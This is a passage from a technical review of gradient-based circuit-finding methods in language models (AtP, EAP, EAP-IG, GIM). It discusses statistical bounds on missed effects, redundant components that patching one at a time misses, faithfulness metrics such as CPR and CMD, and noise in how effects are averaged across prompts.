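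Testing thousands of components usually calls for a correction, because some tests will give the wrong result by chance. It isn't needed here, because the researcher accepts θ only if every component passes. If a component had an effect of at least θ, the researcher would accept θ only if that component's test gave the wrong result, and at 99% confidence the chance of that is at most 1%.

However, the limit can be much higher than any effect that was actually missed. Even if none of the five million components had an effect, the largest d would typically be more than five times the denominator in magnitude by chance, or about 0.15 in this example. The 99% limit for the whole set would then be about 0.22. Halving that limit would take roughly four times as many runs. Setting aside the highest-scoring components first helps because their large effects would otherwise add noise to every comparison.

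Kramár and colleagues calculated these limits for Pythia-12B at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence, using different numbers of runs. In one case, a component with a fairly large effect remained outside the top 1,024, and the limit settled near that component's true effect fairly early. In another case, on a set of prompt pairs, no component with a large effect remained outside the top 1,024, and the limit kept falling as they added runs. In that second case, the procedure took much less compute than verifying the top 1,024 components on every pair. A researcher who only cares about effects above 0.1 could stop adding runs once the limit fell below 0.1.

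The confidence levels are valid only if the measured changes are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues found to be mostly true in their data. They suggest a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the runs, as a more reliable alternative, though it takes more compute.

Like Subsampling, the procedure relies on effects roughly adding up. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the expected value of d is the component's own effect plus the selection probability times the sum of its interactions with the others. Suppose a component has an effect of 0.10 and its interactions add up to −2. On average, d would be 0.08 with a selection probability of 1%, but only 0.04 with a probability of 3%, so the limit could be too low. Using both probabilities would therefore reveal the problem if the estimates were precise enough.

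Strong interactions occur in attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports cases in which removing the two largest attention scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. These cases occurred in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. If two components had no effect separately but an effect of 1.0 together, a selection probability of 1% would give each an average d of only 0.01. The calculated limit could then be well below 0.1 even though the pair mattered a great deal.

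## Whether agreement on single components is the right target

A researcher looking for a circuit wants a set of components that carries out a behaviour together, but every statistic so far scores attributions against the effects of patching one component at a time. A method could therefore match every one of those effects exactly and still lead to a poor circuit.

### Two redundant components

Suppose a model's output score is

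M = a + b − ab + 0.2c,

where a, b and c are the activations of components A, B and C. Each is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. A and B are redundant, because a + b − ab equals 1 as long as either of them is 1.

| Patched in the clean run | Output score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | |
| A | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| A and B together | 0.2 | −1.0 |

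The gradient for a is 1 − b, which is 0 on the clean prompt, so AtP gives A a score of 0. It also gives B 0 and C −0.2. All three scores exactly match the patching effects, but they rank C first. A circuit that contained only C, with A and B at their contrasting values, would keep 17% of the output score, while one that contained only A would keep 83%. Verification doesn't help, because it measures the same single-component effects.

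Patching in the opposite direction helps here. If the researcher starts from the contrasting prompt and restores A alone, the score rises from 0 to 1. But this direction misses components that work only as a pair. If M were ab, restoring either one alone would leave the score at 0, while replacing either one in the clean run would reduce the score to 0.

Zhang and Wang point out that patching two components together adds a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which depends on how one component's gradient changes with the other's activation. For A and B, this term is −1, which is the whole joint effect. Their correction leaves these terms out because circuit-finding tools usually rank components one at a time, and because computing them for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products.

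Edin and colleagues describe a similar redundancy inside attention in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. In their example, a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions with value 1, and a weight of 0 to a third position with value 0. Suppressing the first position's attention score (the input to the softmax) moves its weight to the second position, so the head's output stays at 1. Suppressing both scores reduces the output to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad with two soldiers. Stopping either soldier alone doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither is responsible.

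### Recovering circuits with inaccurate scores

Syed and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that close agreement with patching is necessary. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), keeps the k connections with the largest scores in magnitude. They tested it on three circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, for the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and completing Python docstrings. They compared it with ACDC, an automated search that patches connections directly and removes those that hardly affect the output.

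EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the three tasks and on average across all three. On the remaining task, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. EAP can't use KL divergence because its gradient is zero on the clean run, where it is at its minimum. On the indirect-object task, only six connections outside the known circuit had attribution scores above 0.25 in magnitude.

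Yet these same scores had an R squared of only 0.27 against the patching effects. That comparison covered only the documentation task, which uses a small model. Syed and colleagues were surprised that an approximation to patching could beat a method based on patching itself.

The two results are compatible if the low R squared comes from a few outliers. The outliers that Syed and colleagues examined all started at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. ACDC also removes connections one at a time, so its later measurements depend on its earlier removals. The fact that ACDC did worse than EAP therefore doesn't show that ranking connections by their individual patching effects would do worse too. Syed and colleagues tried such a ranking only on the documentation task, because it took too much compute in GPT-2 small. On that task, running EAP and then ACDC on the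 remaining connections worked better than EAP alone, so direct patching still helped.

They also warn that circuits found by hand are imperfect. A method would score lower for finding a real connection that the earlier researchers missed.

### Overlap and faithfulness

Later researchers have mostly judged circuits by how well they perform once contrasting activations replace everything outside them. This is called faithfulness, and one common version is

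f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the performance, and 1 means that it recovers all of it.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) that overlap with a reference circuit is a poor guide to faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For the greater-than task, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%. If a behaviour depends on a chain of components, leaving out one can break it, but an overlap score gives that component the same weight as any other.

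Overlap with circuits found by activation patching can mislead in the same way. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of about 250 connections. The EAP circuit shared more connections with the patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but its faithfulness was quite poor, while the patching and EAP-IG circuits both had good faithfulness. They think EAP probably missed one crucial connection, from the model's inputs to the first MLP layer.

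This is good evidence against counting shared connections, but not against using patching effects as a reference, because the circuit built from patching effects was faithful. If the missing connection had a large patching effect, measuring the share of the total effect that EAP captured would have revealed the problem.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits without a reference circuit. Each method supplies importance scores or a series of circuits, and the benchmark measures their faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It then computes two areas, and Edin and colleagues give the formulas:

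CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

where k runs from 0 to 1 and Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can do better than the whole model.

Neither area requires choosing a single circuit size, but both give large circuits most of the weight. Under the benchmark's trapezoidal rule, circuits with at least 20% of the connections account for 85% of the result, and circuits with 1% or fewer account for 1.4%. Random scores achieve an average CPR of 0.27, of which the complete model alone contributes 0.25. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand would learn more from the faithfulness curve at small sizes.

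### A method that finds better circuits but worse heads

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes AtP's backward pass to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together, rather than one alone. The main change is to recompute the attention weights with a softmax temperature of 2, which makes them more even. In the example with two redundant positions, suppose the third position has a weight of 0.009 instead of 0. The higher temperature raises this weight to 0.063, and the gradients for the two redundant scores, which otherwise nearly cancel, become several times as large.

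The other two changes, to normalisation layers and to products of two signals, resemble RelP's. GIM halves the gradient for products. Edin and colleagues explain this with an activation x that contributes 4x to a query and 5x to a key, so that their product is 20x². Changing x from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, so halving it gives the correct value. For small changes, halving makes the estimate less accurate. Changing x from 3 to 2.9 lowers the product by 11.8. The gradient estimate is 12, and GIM's would be 6.

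GIM had an average CPR of 2.13 over eleven model-task combinations from the benchmark, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. It did about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. Because CPR keeps the signs of the scores while CMD ignores them, Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones. They also object that CMD penalises a method for finding components with large negative effects, because these enter the circuit and lower its faithfulness.

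Zhang and Wang compared GIM and AtP with the effects of patching single attention heads, and GIM did worse. Its top-5 relative error was higher on 12 of 13 tasks. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, for example, the error was 55% with GIM and 18% with AtP. GIM's overlap with the true top five or ten heads was also lower in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, for Llama-3.1-8B on factual completion, the top-five overlap was 24% with GIM and 46% with AtP.

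They conclude that accuracy on single components and faithfulness of circuits are distinct objectives. However, three details make the comparison less clear-cut:

- In a separate test over the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, so its scores may be worse mainly for the most important heads.
- Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM only as a change to the softmax step, so they may not have tested the complete method.
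- For rankings averaged over prompts, they report identical values for GIM and AtP on two of three tasks, including Kendall's tau to three decimals. On one of these tasks, GIM's top-five overlap on single prompts was 18 percentage points lower, which is hard to reconcile with identical rankings.

It is also unclear how much of GIM's success comes from estimating joint effects. Edin and colleagues removed GIM's changes one at a time in a related test, which measured how much the output fell when they deleted the highest-scoring input words. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the temperature change altered the result by at most 0.06 in any of five models, while removing the halving lowered it by 0.24 to 0.50. The halving corrects the estimate for a single activation that affects both of the signals being multiplied, so it doesn't require a second component. But the test scored input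 words rather than connections, and the temperature change may matter more for circuits.

### Separating the approximation from the target

One argument for comparing single effects is that it tests only how well the attribution scores approximate the patching effects. A circuit score depends on that accuracy, but also on whether single effects are the right target, whether the researcher keeps the signs, and which circuit sizes count most, so the score alone doesn't show why a circuit is poor.

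Researchers can separate the first two by also building circuits from exact patching effects. The table gives CPR for the six settings where Zhang and Wang tested the five-step version of their correction. The other columns come from Edin and colleagues and include exact patching effects for three settings.

| Model and task | EAP | Five-step correction | Exact patching effects | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
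| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.20 | 2.24 | 2.30 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.26 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.29 | 2.15 | – | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.97 | – | 1.64 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, school science | 1.08 | 1.94 | – | 1.53 | 2.36 |

For GPT-2, using exact effects instead of EAP's estimates nearly doubles CPR, and GIM does no better than exact effects, so EAP's problem there is its approximation. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice questions, exact effects do no better than EAP, while GIM scores almost three times as high. This suggests that the effects of single components are the wrong target for that task, and that estimating them more accurately wouldn't help.

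The five-step correction complicates the second conclusion. It estimates the same single effects as exact patching, so a perfect version should score the same, but it scores higher in both Qwen settings. The two studies may have used different prompts to compute the scores, or small errors may have happened to help. The studies' EAP results mostly agree closely, but for Gemma on school science questions, Zhang and Wang report 1.43 and the other study reports 1.08.

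More accurate estimates of single effects generally led to better circuits. The five-step correction had a higher CPR than EAP in all six settings and a lower CMD in five. GIM's CPR was higher still in five settings and about equal in the sixth. EAP-IG doesn't aim at single effects either, because it changes all the activations together as it averages the gradients, so its scores include interactions.

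Edin and colleagues say that the choice between single and joint effects depends on the causal question. A joint estimate makes sense if the change being studied would affect all the interacting attention scores. GIM assumes that it would, though they acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong for some inputs and models.

A researcher could also keep the same statistics and replace the reference values with the effects of patching components together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to patch every pair on a handful of prompts. One layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs. At 4 milliseconds each, patching them all would take nearly five days for a single prompt and would still not detect redundancy among three or more neurons.

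### Averages, signs and noise

Even for single components, the reference values depend on how researchers combine effects across prompts. A neuron with an effect of 1.0 on two prompts out of 100 and none on the others has an average effect of 0.02. It would rank below a neuron with an effect of 0.03 on every prompt, although it matters far more on the two prompts where it has an effect.

Averaging over prompts probably hides more variation for neurons than for larger components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured what share of a single prompt's circuit consists of components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG scores, the median over models and tasks was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons. They used attribution scores rather than patching effects, so errors that vary from prompt to prompt may account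 for part of the difference. Still, a method that matches the average effects of neurons may be a poor guide to which neurons matter on a given prompt.

Syed and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues take them afterwards for their reference effects, so the two targets differ. Taking absolute values first prevents opposite effects from cancelling, but it also accumulates noise.

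Suppose a component has no real effect, but rounding errors give it measured effects with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. Averaging the magnitudes of these effects would give about 0.04, however many prompts the researcher used. If the researcher instead averaged the signed effects and then took the magnitude, the result would typically be about 0.004 with 100 prompts and would shrink further with more.

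The order of small effects can also depend on which prompts the researcher chose. Suppose two heads have true average effects of 0.010 and 0.012, and each head's effect varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. A sample of 100 prompts would put them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,400 prompts. Most components have small effects, so most of the pairs that Kendall's tau compares over the whole list may be like this one. Zhang and Wang give their ranking results without confidence intervals, which makes changes in tau of 0.002 hard to interpret.

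Attribution scores vary too. Zhang and Wang cite a variance analysis in which Méloux, Peyrard and Portet found EAP-IG unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams in a competition based on the same benchmark as the GIM results improved their circuits by filtering out components with unstable contributions or by combining several methods.

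Comparing scores and effects on the same prompts hides this instability. An unusual prompt that raises a head's patching effect will often raise its attribution score too, so the two rankings can agree closely even if neither would hold up on new prompts. This is acceptable when testing the approximation, which only has to be accurate on the prompts used. A researcher who wants to know which components matter for the task in general could compute the scores on half of the prompts and the patching effects on the other half.
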